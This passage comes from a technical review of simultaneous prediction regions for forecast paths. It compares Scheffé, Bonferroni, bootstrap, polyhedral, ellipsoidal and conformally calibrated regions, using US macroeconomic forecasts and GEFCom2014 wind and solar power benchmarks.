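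Wolf and Wunderli make a more fundamental objection. *Path Forecast Evaluation*, an early draft by Jordà and Marcellino (2007), assumes that forecast errors multiplied by the square root of the sample size become normal as the sample grows. Taken literally, this means that the errors shrink to zero. The error in an estimated average does shrink to zero, and a central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. But a forecast error also contains the future shock, which does not shrink and need not be normal. In practice, the bands do include future shocks. With 400 quarters of data, Staszewska-Bystrova's 68% Scheffé band for the next quarter's inflation was 1.95 points wide, almost exactly two standard deviations of the quarterly shock. The part of the objection that matters to users is therefore the normality assumption.

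The same distinction applies to the 2026 paper on Markov switchbacks from the theory section. Its eight-step curve was an estimated response to a treatment, so the failure of its marginal bands to cover the whole curve at once does not measure forecast coverage.

If the forecaster estimates the covariance matrix from past errors, the length of the record matters most. A matrix for 12 periods has 78 different entries, and in the simulations the forecaster estimated them from 40 or 80 past paths. With normal shocks and a correct model, the Scheffé band's joint coverage averaged 5 percentage points lower with 40 paths than with known parameters, and 3 points lower with 80. When the variance of the shocks changed over time, the losses were 9 points with 40 paths and 5 to 6 points with 80. Bonferroni needs only the 12 variances, and its losses with normal shocks were smaller, at 3 points with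 40 paths and 2 points with 80.

Past errors are worth using despite that drawback when the model is badly wrong. Jordà and colleagues simulated a forecaster who believes that the AR(1) process is pure noise and always predicts zero. This model implies independent errors, for which the Scheffé band is narrower than the marginal intervals, but the actual errors are correlated. Compared with a band built from 1,000 past paths, the model's own band lost 26 points of joint coverage on average, even with 100 observations to estimate the variance. A band from 80 past errors lost 4 points and one from 40 lost 8. The Bonferroni band lost only 2 points because the wrong model still implied the right variance.

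### Letting a few periods fall outside

In an earlier version of their paper, *Empirical Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Path-Forecasts* (2010), Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino argued that whole-path coverage is the wrong target because it counts a two-year inflation forecast as a failure if 23 months are almost right and the last is poor. They proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which in hypothesis testing is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Wolf and Wunderli replied in the 2012 version of their paper that this changes nothing for prediction regions. Every period that falls outside the region counts as a false alarm, so the share is 1 if there is any miss and 0 if there is none, and its expected value is the probability of at least one miss.

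Their alternative lets up to $k-1$ periods fall outside the band. The only change to the bootstrap is in step 3, where the forecaster records the $k$-th largest standardised error instead of the largest. With $k = 3$ and 24 periods, at least 22 periods lie inside the band with probability $p$.

For 24 independent normal errors and $p = 0.9$, the half-width falls from 2.85 standard deviations at $k = 1$ to 2.28 at $k = 2$ and 1.99 at $k = 3$. Ordinary marginal 95% intervals, whose half-width is 1.96, are therefore almost wide enough to contain at least 22 of 24 independent outcomes with 90% probability.

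The reduction in root volume from allowing two misses depends on how errors are correlated across periods. In the simulations with 400 observations and 24 periods, it was 29% for the moving-average process and 26% for the alternating one, but only 11% for the persistent AR(2). When errors persist, a path that leaves the band usually stays outside for several periods, so it seldom has two or fewer misses. Coverage remained close to 90% in all three cases.

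The guarantee limits how many periods fall outside the band, but not how far outside they fall, so a user has to decide whether the misses are tolerable. A central bank can accept one month of inflation outside the band, but for a battery that must not run empty, a single hour far below the band may be enough to make the schedule infeasible.

### US growth and the Federal Reserve's forecasts

Wolf and Wunderli also compared the methods on quarterly growth in US real gross domestic product from 1947 to 2011. They fitted an autoregressive model to a moving window of 120 quarters, forecast the next 12, and recorded whether the nominal 90% band contained the whole path. They made 126 such forecasts.

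| Band | Paths covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 81 of 126 | 64.3% |
| Scheffé | 92 of 126 | 73.0% |
| Envelope of closest paths | 111 of 126 | 88.1% |
| Largest standardised error, $k = 1$ | 113 of 126 | 89.7% |
| Same, $k = 2$ | 108 of 126 | 85.7% |
| Same, $k = 3$ | 110 of 126 | 87.3% |

*For $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, a path counts as covered if at most one or two quarters fall outside.*

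The methods rank in the same order as in the simulations, but the coverage of the two bootstrap methods differs by only two paths. The paths also overlap, because a new three-year path starts each quarter, and the record contains only about 11 separate three-year stretches. With so few, the standard error at 90% coverage is about 9 percentage points. Even the Scheffé band's shortfall of 17 points is less than two standard errors, so the evidence against it comes more from the simulations than from these data.

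In the growth forecasts, the Scheffé band for the path starting in late 2011 was widest in the seventh quarter and then narrowed slightly, although a forecast three years ahead is no more certain than one two years ahead. It narrowed because the errors add up slowly at that distance, while the factor $\sqrt{\chi^2_{j,p}/j}$ keeps falling.

Federal Reserve staff prepare the Greenbook forecasts before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, and publish them five years later without the model. The forecasts are therefore a natural test for bands built from past errors. Jordà and colleagues used the forecasts from 1974 to 2003 of inflation and output growth in the current quarter and the next four. They estimated each covariance matrix from the 40 most recent paths in the sample and tested the bands on 75 later ones. The table gives the share of paths that fell entirely inside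 the bands.

| Band | Inflation, nominal 68% | Inflation, nominal 95% | Growth, nominal 68% | Growth, nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 31% | 88% | 27% | 73% |
| Bonferroni | 79% | 92% | 72% | 100% |
| Scheffé | 60% | 93% | 51% | 91% |

Only 15 of these five-quarter paths fit into the test period without overlap, so the standard error of coverage is about 12 percentage points at the 68% level and 6 at the 95% level. Even with errors this large, the marginal bands clearly fail in three of the four columns, but the sample is too small to distinguish Bonferroni from Scheffé. The US economy also became much steadier in the mid-1980s, so the first bands, built from the errors of 1974 to 1985, were probably too wide for the years that followed. That would raise coverage and may be why the Bonferroni band for growth contained every path.

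### Where real forecast errors differ

These simulations exclude events like the shift in the 1980s, because each simulated process follows the same rules throughout. The proofs and the bootstrap also rely on this assumption. Wolf and Wunderli doubted it for US growth, and used only the latest 30 years of data to forecast 2011 to 2014. Bands built from past forecast errors require only that the distribution of those errors stays the same, even if the economy changes, but the Greenbook record probably violates this weaker condition too. A bootstrap that resamples past shocks does not account for a shock larger than any in the record.

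Simulations also tend to introduce one difficulty at a time. Wolf and Wunderli tested heavy-tailed and skewed shocks only with a model of the right form, and models of the wrong form only with normal shocks. Jordà and colleagues combined the two, but only for the forecaster who always predicts zero. With 40 past errors, the Scheffé band lost 8 points of coverage under normal shocks and 11 when the variance also changed over time. None of the simulated processes has the features that make wind and solar power hard to forecast, such as limits at zero and full capacity or a spread that depends on the level of the forecast.

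Real datasets contain all these difficulties at once, but they are rarely large enough to rank methods that are nearly equal. In the simulations with 400 observations, the coverage of the two bootstrap bands differed by about 4 points at 24 periods for the alternating process. A test needs more than 200 independent paths to detect a shortfall of that size from a nominal 90% at two standard errors. For three-year forecasts of economic growth, that would take over 600 years of data, whereas a wind farm with day-ahead forecasts would have enough within eight months if its daily errors were independent.

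## Benchmarks on wind and solar power data

The main tests of joint regions for wind and solar power use about eight months of daily forecasts, so at a nominal 90% they can detect only coverage errors of about four percentage points or more. Most use data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014), which released hourly output and weather forecasts for ten wind farms in Australia and three adjacent solar zones. Golestaneh and various co-authors used these data in three studies, on polyhedra, ellipsoids and boxes.

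### Boxes that barely shrink

In 2015, Bessa evaluated boxes from adjusted intervals and Chebyshev bands on data from three real wind farms. Golestaneh and colleagues cite the results in their ellipsoid study and report that the boxes with low nominal coverage were too wide and that box size changed little between coverage levels. Bessa and colleagues later built the same kind of box from weather-model runs for a farm in northern Spain, and the low-coverage boxes were again wider than the marginal intervals. Golestaneh and Gooi found little difference in width between solar power boxes below and above 50% coverage.

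This follows from the number of dimensions, as the theory section explained, and affects other shapes too, although Golestaneh and colleagues treat it as a weakness of boxes. For 24 independent normal errors, a 95% box is 1.96 times as wide as a 5% box, while a 95% ellipsoid is only 1.62 times as wide as a 5% ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is therefore worse for a user who wants a clearly smaller region at low coverage.

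### The design of the main benchmark

The most complete comparison is the polyhedra study by Golestaneh and colleagues. The wind part uses the third of the ten farms. They trained models on January 2012 to April 2013 and tested them on the 245 days from May to December 2013. For each test day they built regions for the first 2, 6, 12 and 24 hours after midnight, at 19 nominal levels from 5% to 95%. Regions covering more hours also reach further ahead, where forecasts are usually less accurate, so part of any increase in size comes from the longer horizon rather than the number of hours. The solar part has only three dimensions, the noon outputs of the three zones, and its test period is one year from June 2013.

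The regions were built from different forecasts. Golestaneh and colleagues centred their polyhedra on forecasts from a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, whose root mean square error was 15.4% of capacity for wind and 14.1% for solar. They forecast the covariance matrix with a DCC-GARCH model, which they refitted every 20 days, and set the scale each day from the errors of the previous 60 days.

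The boxes were built by estimating marginal quantiles from 2.5% to 97.5% with quantile regression, generating 500 scenarios and applying adjusted intervals. Their limits could not go below zero or above the 99.5% quantile of each hour's forecast. A difference between a box and a polyhedron in this benchmark can thus come from the shape, the underlying forecast, the method of setting the size, or the 99.5% limit.

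### Convex hulls and the boxes that planners use

The convex hulls of the 500 scenarios covered fewer and fewer days as the number of hours rose, much as the geometry predicts.

| Quantities forecast together | Hull coverage, observed | Hull coverage, 500 normal scenarios | Robust box coverage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, wind | 90.4% | 97.9% | 25% |
| 3 zones, solar | 90% | 93.5% | – |
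| 4 hours, wind | 72% | 86% | – |
| 6 hours, wind | 56% | 62% | 10% |
| 12 hours, wind | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 24 hours, wind | almost 0% | below 0.01% | 0% |

*Observed values from Golestaneh and colleagues. The third column follows from the miss rates in the previous table of hull coverage and assumes scenarios that match reality exactly.*

Golestaneh and colleagues advise against using hulls in more than four dimensions. Over two hours, about 24 of the 245 days fell outside the hull, compared with about 5 expected if the scenarios had been drawn from the correct distribution and that distribution were normal. Over four hours, about 69 days fell outside, compared with about 34 expected. Wind power is not normally distributed, so the expected numbers are rough, but the excess is large enough to suggest that the scenarios were too narrow, or in the wrong place, in the first hours of the night.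 The boxes also used scenarios, so the same errors probably affected them.

Trimming the hull reduced its coverage over two hours from 90% to 87%, or about eight fewer days covered. Golestaneh and colleagues still recommend trimming because it made the hull much smaller.

The last column of the table shows a region that planners already use, the box part of the uncertainty-budget polyhedron. The box is centred on the point forecast and has a half-width of 20% of that forecast. It contained the actual outcomes on a quarter of the days over a two-hour horizon and on none over 24 hours. Golestaneh and colleagues also tried the budget constraint without the box, with an uncertainty budget of 2, and it covered about 36% of two-hour outcomes.

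The interval widths explain most of the poor results, which have been attributed to the missing correlation. For a forecast of 40% of capacity, the interval runs from 32% to 48%. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 15.4 percentage points, the interval contains the outcome about 40% of the time at a single hour, and joint coverage across hours cannot exceed that. For a fixed box, positive correlation between normal errors can only raise the joint coverage. The result is evidence against the 20% rule, and wider intervals would have covered more days with a box of the same shape.

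### Why the polyhedra were better calibrated

Golestaneh and colleagues found that, at the levels they chose in advance, marginal intervals failed increasingly as the dimension grew. They call the calibration of the adjusted-interval boxes "woefully inadequate" and that of the polyhedra $P^1$ and $P^\infty$ fairly stable in all dimensions. Three features of the study's design favoured the polyhedra.

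The largest difference between the methods is probably the daily rescaling on past errors, which keeps the expected coverage close to nominal for any shape, even a badly chosen one. An ellipsoid with a random covariance matrix would have the same expected coverage after the same rescaling, and so would a box if the forecaster multiplied all its widths by a factor chosen from the last 60 days. Golestaneh and colleagues never rescaled the boxes on measured output, so every error in the marginal forecasts and the copula carried over to the boxes. The calibration results are therefore good evidence for rescaling but weak evidence for choosing between a box and a polyhedron.

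The limit at the 99.5% quantile also reduces the boxes' coverage. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, output exceeds that quantile on 0.5% of days at each hour, and any such day falls outside the box. Over 24 hours this can exclude up to 12% of days, or 11.3% if the hours are independent. A nominal 95% box may miss only 5% of days, so with losses that large no box under the limit could reach its nominal coverage. Real forecast errors persist from hour to hour, which concentrates the exceedances in fewer days and reduces the loss. The limit also has no effect on days when the 99.5% quantile is already full capacity. Over two hours the loss is at most 1%.

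The small number of scenarios increases the shortfall further, as shown in the section on adjusted intervals. With 500 scenarios and 24 independent hours, a nominal 95% box contains only 91% of new days.

If the boxes failed by as much as Golestaneh and colleagues describe, test noise cannot explain the failure, because the standard error over 245 days is at most 3.2 percentage points at any nominal level. However, all 19 levels are tested on the same days, so the results are not independent, and a few months of unusual weather can shift the whole calibration curve in one direction.

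### How much smaller the polyhedra were

Golestaneh and colleagues compared volumes on ten randomly selected days for each dimension. On the first of those days, the 80% box over 12 hours had more than 100 times the volume of the 80% $P^1$. Since $100^{1/12} \approx 1.47$, this is equivalent to the box being about 47% wider in each hour.

A ratio of 100 on one day is close to what geometry predicts and does not depend on any special property of the data. For 12 independent normal errors, the 80% box has about 3.2 times the volume of $P^1$ because of its corners, which is equivalent to 10% more width per hour. Correlation increases the ratio. If the correlation between hours $i$ and $j$ is $0.76^{|i-j|}$, where 0.76 is the value in the study's two-hour example, the Šidák box is about 370 times as large as $P^1$, and an exact box would be somewhat smaller.

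The two regions in the ratio also have the same nominal coverage but may have had different actual coverage. If an 80% box contained 90% of the days, that alone would make its volume about 3.6 times as large as needed. A fair comparison would first adjust both regions to the same empirical coverage on past data and then report root volumes over all 245 days.

A region with a small volume can still have wide limits at individual hours. For 12 normal errors, the limit on the sum of absolute values in an 80% $P^1$ is about 11.3. A single entry of $z$ can make up the whole sum, so $P^1$ allows an error of 11.3 standard deviations at the last hour, as long as the errors at the other hours follow it in the way the correlation predicts. The ellipsoid allows 4.0 standard deviations there and the Šidák box 2.4. With a standard deviation of 15.4% of capacity, $P^1$ therefore allows any output from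 zero to full capacity at the last hour.

Golestaneh and colleagues rank $P^1$ best overall because it was the smallest. A planner who must respect a limit at one hour would prefer the box, because $P^1$ includes far more extreme values at that hour.

### Ellipsoids and outliers in the same benchmark

The polyhedra study also tests ellipsoids over six hours, using the same point and covariance forecasts and a scale that Golestaneh and colleagues refitted every 30 days. The ellipsoids and polyhedra had comparable calibration errors, and their 85% regions had comparable volumes on 30 random days. For normal errors, the root volume of $P^1$ exceeds the ellipsoid's by only a few per cent, so both the 30 days and the 245 were too few to rank the two shapes. Golestaneh and colleagues prefer polyhedra because they take less computation to rescale and keep a linear planning problem linear.

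They also tested how much a few bad measurements change the regions by replacing six random measurements in the training data with artificial outliers and rebuilding the two-hour regions.

| Region | Change in empirical coverage | Change in volume at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Box (adjusted intervals) | 1.5 points | 0.048 |
| $P^1$ | 0.7 points | 0.012 |
| $P^\infty$ | 0.9 points | 0.020 |
| Convex hull | 3 points | 0.044 |

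*Volumes are areas here, where 1 is the full range from zero to capacity at both hours.*

The polyhedra changed least. However, 0.7 points of coverage is about two test days, and 1.5 points is about four. The boxes and hulls also depend on randomly drawn scenarios, so they would vary between runs even without outliers. The changes in volume are more informative because they do not depend on whether a few days fall just inside or outside the regions.

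### Solar boxes with two copulas

Golestaneh and Gooi tested whether a better model of the dependence gives better boxes. They forecast the power of one solar zone for the 11 hours from 7:00 to 17:00 and evaluated the boxes on the 245 days from June 2013 to January 2014. The R-vine copula fitted the data far better than the Gaussian one, but its boxes were hardly narrower and slightly worse calibrated.

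The two models' scenarios were almost equally good. Golestaneh and Gooi scored them with the energy score, which measures the distance between the scenarios and the observed day, and the variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of hours and so responds more to errors in the dependence. Lower scores are better, and the R-vine reduced the energy score by 0.2% and the variogram score by 0.3%. It also had a much better value for the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters, even though the values imply that it had 76 parameters against 55. For this zone, the much better statistical fit made no practical difference to the forecasts or the boxes.

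For both copulas, the average gap between nominal and empirical coverage was at least three times the 2.1 points expected from chance alone over 245 days. The Gaussian boxes contained too many days at low nominal levels and too few at high ones, while the R-vine boxes mostly contained too few. Sampling 500 scenarios accounts for some of the shortfall at high levels but cannot account for the Gaussian boxes' excess at low levels.

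The boxes were also large. The 95% Gaussian boxes had an average volume of 0.0049, the same as a box with a width of 62% of capacity at each of the 11 hours. A few very wide boxes on changeable days can dominate this average, so a typical day's box may have been narrower. An average of the 11th roots of the volumes would have been easier to interpret.

### Scores for ellipsoids

Golestaneh and colleagues tested their ellipsoids for 2, 11 and 24 hours on three series from GEFCom2014: 532 days of electricity prices, 245 days of power from the second wind farm and 245 days of power from one solar zone. They compared ellipsoids with fitted scales against Gaussian ellipsoids, which have the same centre and covariance matrix but take their scale from the chi-squared distribution.

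The coverage of the Gaussian ellipsoids was off by up to 47 percentage points. They contained too many days at low nominal coverage and too few at high coverage. The ellipsoids were well calibrated when Golestaneh and colleagues tested them on artificial data drawn from normal distributions with the forecast means and covariances, so the failure on real data comes from forecast errors that are not normal, or whose covariance the model forecasts badly. The problem was mild for ellipsoids covering only two hours. With a fixed scale of 4, these would contain 86.5% of normal outcomes, and they contained 90% of the outcomes for prices and 82% for both wind and solar power.

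The table gives their combined score for coverage and size, added up over the 19 coverage levels. Lower is better.

| Series | Scale | 2 hours | 11 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Fitted | 0.119 | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| Prices | Gaussian | 0.914 | 1.034 | 0.794 |
| Wind | Fitted | 1.023 | 1.369 | 2.119 |
| Wind | Gaussian | 1.483 | 4.228 | 4.223 |
| Solar | Fitted | 0.570 | 0.562 | – |
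| Solar | Gaussian | 1.745 | 2.411 | – |

The fitted scales score better in every case, by a factor of 7 to 13 for prices but only 1.4 to 3 for wind. The comparison favours them because Golestaneh and colleagues fitted them by minimising this same score on the training data, whereas the Gaussian ellipsoids' scale was set without using past errors. Neither method was fitted on the test days, so the improvement is real, but it again reflects the benefit of setting the region's size from past errors.

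The score cannot say whether the fitted ellipsoids were small, because, as the first section noted, a calibrated region of constant size scores zero however large it is. If the size varies from day to day, a second term enters. With $v_t$ for the root volume on day $t$ and $\bar v$ for its average, the quantity inside the absolute value is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\xi_t - p)\,v_t = (\hat p - p)\,\bar v + \operatorname{Cov}(\xi_t, v_t).$$

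In a finite test, the empirical coverage $\hat p$ differs slightly from $p$ by chance, so a larger region tends to score a little worse, but this penalty disappears as the test grows. The covariance term has some use because it penalises a region that has the right coverage on average but misses mostly on days when the region is small.

Golestaneh and colleagues checked the score in a simulation with 24 normal errors, in which the correlation between hours $i$ and $j$ was $e^{-|i-j|/4}$. The true ellipsoid scored better than ellipsoids with the wrong centre, variances, correlation or scale. But they did not resize the wrong ellipsoids, so each mistake also changed the coverage, which the score does detect.

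A harder test would be a calibrated region of the wrong shape, such as a ball that ignores the correlation but is large enough to hold 90% of outcomes. In their simulation, this ball would be about 1.75 times as wide per hour as the true 90% ellipsoid and have roughly 700,000 times its volume, but both would score zero in the long run.

The wind scores also raise a question about coverage. If the score of 2.119 for 24 hours is a sum over 19 levels, as the definition implies, it averages 0.11 per level. A region between zero and full capacity has a root volume of at most 1, so if its size never changed, its coverage would have to differ from the nominal level by at least 11 points on average. Golestaneh and colleagues, however, call the calibration close to ideal. The sizes did change from day to day, so the covariance term may explain the difference, in which case the ellipsoids' coverage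 depended strongly on their size. Another possible explanation is that the volumes include parts of the ellipsoids outside the feasible range.

Measuring volume inside that range is difficult in 24 dimensions. Instead of scattering random points across the whole range, Golestaneh and colleagues scatter them only in the smallest box around the ellipsoid, which is more efficient. If the hours are independent, about one point in 3,100 lands inside the ellipsoid for 12 hours, but only about one in 9 billion does for 24 hours. Correlation makes hits even rarer. They tried up to 100,000 points. The polyhedra study, which also uses random points, compares volumes only up to 12 hours.

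### Whether the scenarios match real days

A box built by adjusting intervals can be no better than the scenarios used to adjust them. The benchmark by Golestaneh and colleagues uses the scenario generator from *Generation and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (Golestaneh, Gooi and Pinson, 2016). Two of the checks in that paper, a reliability diagram and a histogram of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to the observed values, pool results across lead times. Both test one value at a time, so scenarios with the wrong correlation could pass them.

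Thorarinsdottir, Løland and Lenkoski (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production*, tested forecasts of whole trajectories of Germany's total wind power in 2011 and 2012. They predicted the cube root of hourly production from the average forecast wind speed over the northern half of the country, using the most recent 100 days to estimate the model. One version estimated the hours and their correlation together. Two simpler versions first treated the errors at different hours as independent, then added the correlation with a Gaussian copula.

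The test of the 24-hour trajectories ranked each observed day among simulated days by how central its curve was. A curve's centrality was the number of pairs of curves it lay between at each hour, averaged over the day. If the simulated days resemble the real ones, the observed day is equally likely to take any rank, so a histogram of ranks over many days is flat. The two versions with independent errors clearly failed this test. After the copula step, all three versions were about equally well calibrated.

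The copula also improved forecasts of quantities that depend on several hours. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures in megawatts how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome. Compared with assuming independent errors, the copula lowered the score by 19% for total production over 72 hours, from 37,712 to 30,465 MW, and by 44% for the highest hourly production, from 1,679 to 935 MW. Copula scenarios can therefore represent the dependence in regional wind power well enough for such forecasts.

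The result applies only partly to boxes for single farms. The combined output of thousands of turbines spread over a country almost never reaches zero or full capacity, the limits that make a single farm hard to model. The ranking test also averages over the day. A path that leaves a box at one hour is a miss for the box, but that hour contributes only 1/24 of the average count. The trajectories could therefore pass the test and still give boxes with the wrong coverage at 90% or 95%. The marginal intervals were slightly too narrow in the two simpler versions, where the 80% intervals for the first day contained the actual output 77% of the time. The version that estimated everything jointly reached 81%, but its intervals were 25% wider.

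For solar power, *Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production – Part 2* (2019) reports that adding a copula improved the final score in every case and helped considerably more than building the dependence into a joint model. The simplest version, which estimated each hour separately and then added the copula, gave the best forecasts of the 72-hour total. These results support the two-step method used to construct the boxes.

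Solar output remains difficult to forecast around sunrise and sunset. *CoCopula* (2026) uses a copula to combine solar forecasts for the areas of three US grid operators, then corrects the resulting intervals using past data. In Texas (ERCOT) and the central plains (SPP), the correction widened the intervals, most visibly near sunrise and sunset, where the uncorrected copula forecasts had failed to cover the observations. The paper evaluates each hour separately, but this error would affect a joint box more, because a miss in any one hour counts as a miss for the whole day.

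Another weakness of the standard recipe is that it uses the same correlation whatever the weather. Muschinski, Lang and colleagues (2022) tested an alternative in *Predicting power ramps from joint distributions of future wind speeds*, using data from three research platforms in the North Sea and the Baltic. Each site had 1,314 to 1,609 days of data, several times as many as in the GEFCom2014 studies. They forecast the next day's 24 hourly wind speeds as one normal distribution, whose means, variances and correlations all depend on that day's weather-model runs and on the season. They compared it with a Gaussian copula that has a constant correlation matrix, estimated from past forecast errors.

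Muschinski and colleagues' model predicted power ramps (sudden large changes in output) better than the reference methods, including the copula. This is evidence that the dependence between hours varies from day to day in a way that weather models partly predict. However, the data are wind speeds at sea, converted to power with an idealised turbine curve, which avoids much of the difficulty of forecasting output from real wind farms.

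To rate the joint distributions they used the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which for a day $x$ is

$$\log\det\Sigma + (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

The second term is the squared distance that defines an ellipsoid, and the first grows with the ellipsoid's volume, so the score penalises a covariance matrix that is too large or too small. In the simulated example of the ellipsoid study, the true covariance matrix has an average score of 2.5, and a matrix with the right variances but no correlation scores 24. The score would therefore penalise the oversized ball that gets a perfect ellipsoid score. It measures the quality of the covariance forecast, not of the finished region, so it does not replace a check of coverage.

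A region with the right average coverage can still have the wrong coverage in particular weather. Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, studied uncertainty bands for wind power in Great Britain and notes that such bands often fail to deliver their stated coverage. Somers set the size of the bands separately for different levels of forecast wind. Compared with a single correction for all days, this cut the day-ahead energy outside the bands by over 40% in high winds and made the bands narrower overall. These are marginal bands, but the 60-day rescaling of the polyhedra also uses one scale for calm and stormy days, and the GEFCom2014 studies report coverage only as an average over all days.

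## Tests of regions calibrated on held-out data

Split conformal calibration generalizes the daily rescaling that Golestaneh and colleagues applied to their polyhedra, and it has a proven coverage guarantee. It works with any forecasting model and any shape of region, and needs only a set of past cases not used to build the forecast.

### One threshold from past errors

The recipe that Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, give for vectors has four steps.

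1. Choose a score $s(x)$, a single number that grows as the whole day $x$ departs further from its forecast. Fix everything that goes into it, such as the standard deviation of each hour, before going on.
2. Compute the score for $n$ held-out days, using the forecast issued for each day and the output that followed.
3. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)p \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
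4. For a new day, issue the region $\{x : s(x) \le q\}$.

The proof uses only ranks. If the held-out days and the new day are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions. Without ties, it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest held-out score with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $p$ and less than $p + 1/(n+1)$. For a 90% target and 365 held-out days, the forecaster takes the 330th score, and the region contains a new day with probability 90.2%. With 60 days, the correct position is the 55th, one higher than the position used for the polyhedra's rolling scale. With fewer than nine days, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no finite region has the guarantee.

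The guarantee requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but the coverage it gives is an average over all the held-out sets the forecaster might have had. With 365 held-out days, the true coverage varies from set to set around a mean of 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

The condition in step 1 matters most for ellipsoids. If the forecaster estimates the covariance matrix for 24 hours from the same 60 days that set the threshold, the squared Mahalanobis distance of those days averages exactly 24, because the matrix was fitted to them. For a new day with normal errors it averages 41, so the threshold would be far too low. With 365 days the new day's average is 25.8, which reduces the loss of coverage but doesn't remove it.

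### Where the guarantee stops

Days in a time series are not exchangeable. A windy week makes neighbouring errors similar, and forecasts that start every hour overlap.

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, bound the damage for a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Their method sets the threshold from past cases with similar covariates, the variables known when the forecast is issued. If the distribution of the scores changes smoothly with $d$ covariates, the gap between actual and nominal coverage is at most a constant times

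$$n^{-1/(2+d)} + \sqrt{w/n},$$

where $w$ is the number of successive observations that affect one score. The first term is the price of learning how errors depend on the covariates, and the second comes from overlap between scores. With a training window of 100 observations and 4,000 scores, the second term is already 0.16. In three of He and Yang's four simulated designs, however, joint coverage stayed within one point of 90%. They also prove that two scores with the same $w$ can differ greatly in difficulty. For some, the overlap costs nothing, so $w$ alone gives only the worst case.

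Drift is a more serious problem. If the operator replaces the turbines or the weather service changes its model, the old scores no longer represent the new errors, and the rank argument does not apply. Adaptive conformal inference raises the target coverage level after misses and lowers it after hits. This corrects average coverage over time, but the method adjusts only after misses have occurred.

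Even with exchangeable days, the coverage guarantee does not hold for each situation. In one of He and Yang's simulations, the spread of the errors depended on two covariates. One-step intervals from plain split conformal calibration contained about 90% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% in the calmest quarter of cases and only 71% in the most variable quarter. Adaptive conformal inference had almost the same imbalance. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee both nominal coverage at every covariate value and useful regions. Methods that use similar past cases therefore assume smoothness, and perform badly when similar cases are rare.

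### The score fixes the shape

Calibration changes only the threshold, so the score determines the shape of the region. Let $\mu_h$ be the point forecast for hour $h$ and $\sigma_h$ a standard deviation set in advance. Three common scores are

$$\max_h \frac{|x_h - \mu_h|}{\sigma_h}, \qquad \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}, \qquad \min_{s} \lVert x - x_s \rVert .$$

The first gives a joint box, like the max-statistic box but with the multiplier taken from real errors. The second, the Mahalanobis distance, gives an ellipsoid. The third is the distance to the nearest of the day's $S$ scenarios $x_s$. Its region contains every outcome within $q$ of at least one scenario, so it is a union of $S$ balls. Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed this score in 2022 in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*.

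The union of balls uses the same scenarios as the convex hull but avoids its low coverage. With normal errors over 24 hours, balls around 500 scenarios contain 90% of new days once their radius reaches 5.0 standard deviations, and the forecaster can estimate that radius from the held-out days. The region also need not be convex, so if a front arrives either early or late, the balls cluster around the two kinds of day and the region can leave out the days in between that would not occur.

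The balls are round, so they do not reflect the correlation between hours. The forecaster can fix this by first changing to coordinates in which the errors are uncorrelated, as for the polyhedra. The balls then become tilted ellipsoids in the original coordinates.

| Score | Region | Root volume, independent errors | Root volume, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standardised error | Joint box | 5.7 | 3.3–5.7 |
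| Mahalanobis distance | Ellipsoid | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Distance to the nearest of 500 scenarios, in uncorrelated coordinates | Union of ellipsoids | at most 5.0 | at most 2.3 |

*For 24 normal errors with unit variance, 90% joint coverage and a known covariance matrix. In the last column, hours $i$ and $j$ have a correlation of $0.9^{|i-j|}$.*

All three regions in each column have the same coverage. The scenario region is at most 12% wider per hour than the single ellipsoid, which is the smallest possible region for normal errors. It would do better than the ellipsoid only where the ellipsoid's shape doesn't fit the errors.

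*A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) compares the nearest-scenario score and two variants with six other calibrated methods, including a copula-based one for time series. Rousseau and Messoudi point out that regions built from an estimated probability density can also be smaller than boxes because they follow the correlation, but they need a model of the whole distribution and are harder to read.

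### Calibrated boxes and their scales

The first calibrated boxes for forecasts several steps ahead, by Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), used the Bonferroni correction, with a separate threshold for each horizon. This is safe, but for 90% joint coverage over 24 hours, each hour needs a threshold at 99.58%, which takes at least 239 held-out days. Calibrating on each day's largest standardised error takes at least nine. With 365 days, the Bonferroni half-width at each hour is the largest held-out error at that hour, and the joint coverage is at least 93.4%.

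Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau replaced the Bonferroni levels with copula-based ones in 2021, and Sun and Yu extended the idea to multi-step forecasts in 2024. In the simplest version, the forecaster gives every hour the same marginal level and raises it until the box holds a share $p$ of the held-out days. This is the method of adjusted intervals with past errors in place of scenarios, and the box likewise tends to hold a smaller share of new days than of the days used to set its limits. With 365 days and 24 independent hours, the box for a 90% target leaves out the largest error at each hour. It holds about 94% of those 365 days but only 88% of new days. Rousseau and Messoudi therefore describe the coverage of such boxes as correct only in the limit of many calibration cases.

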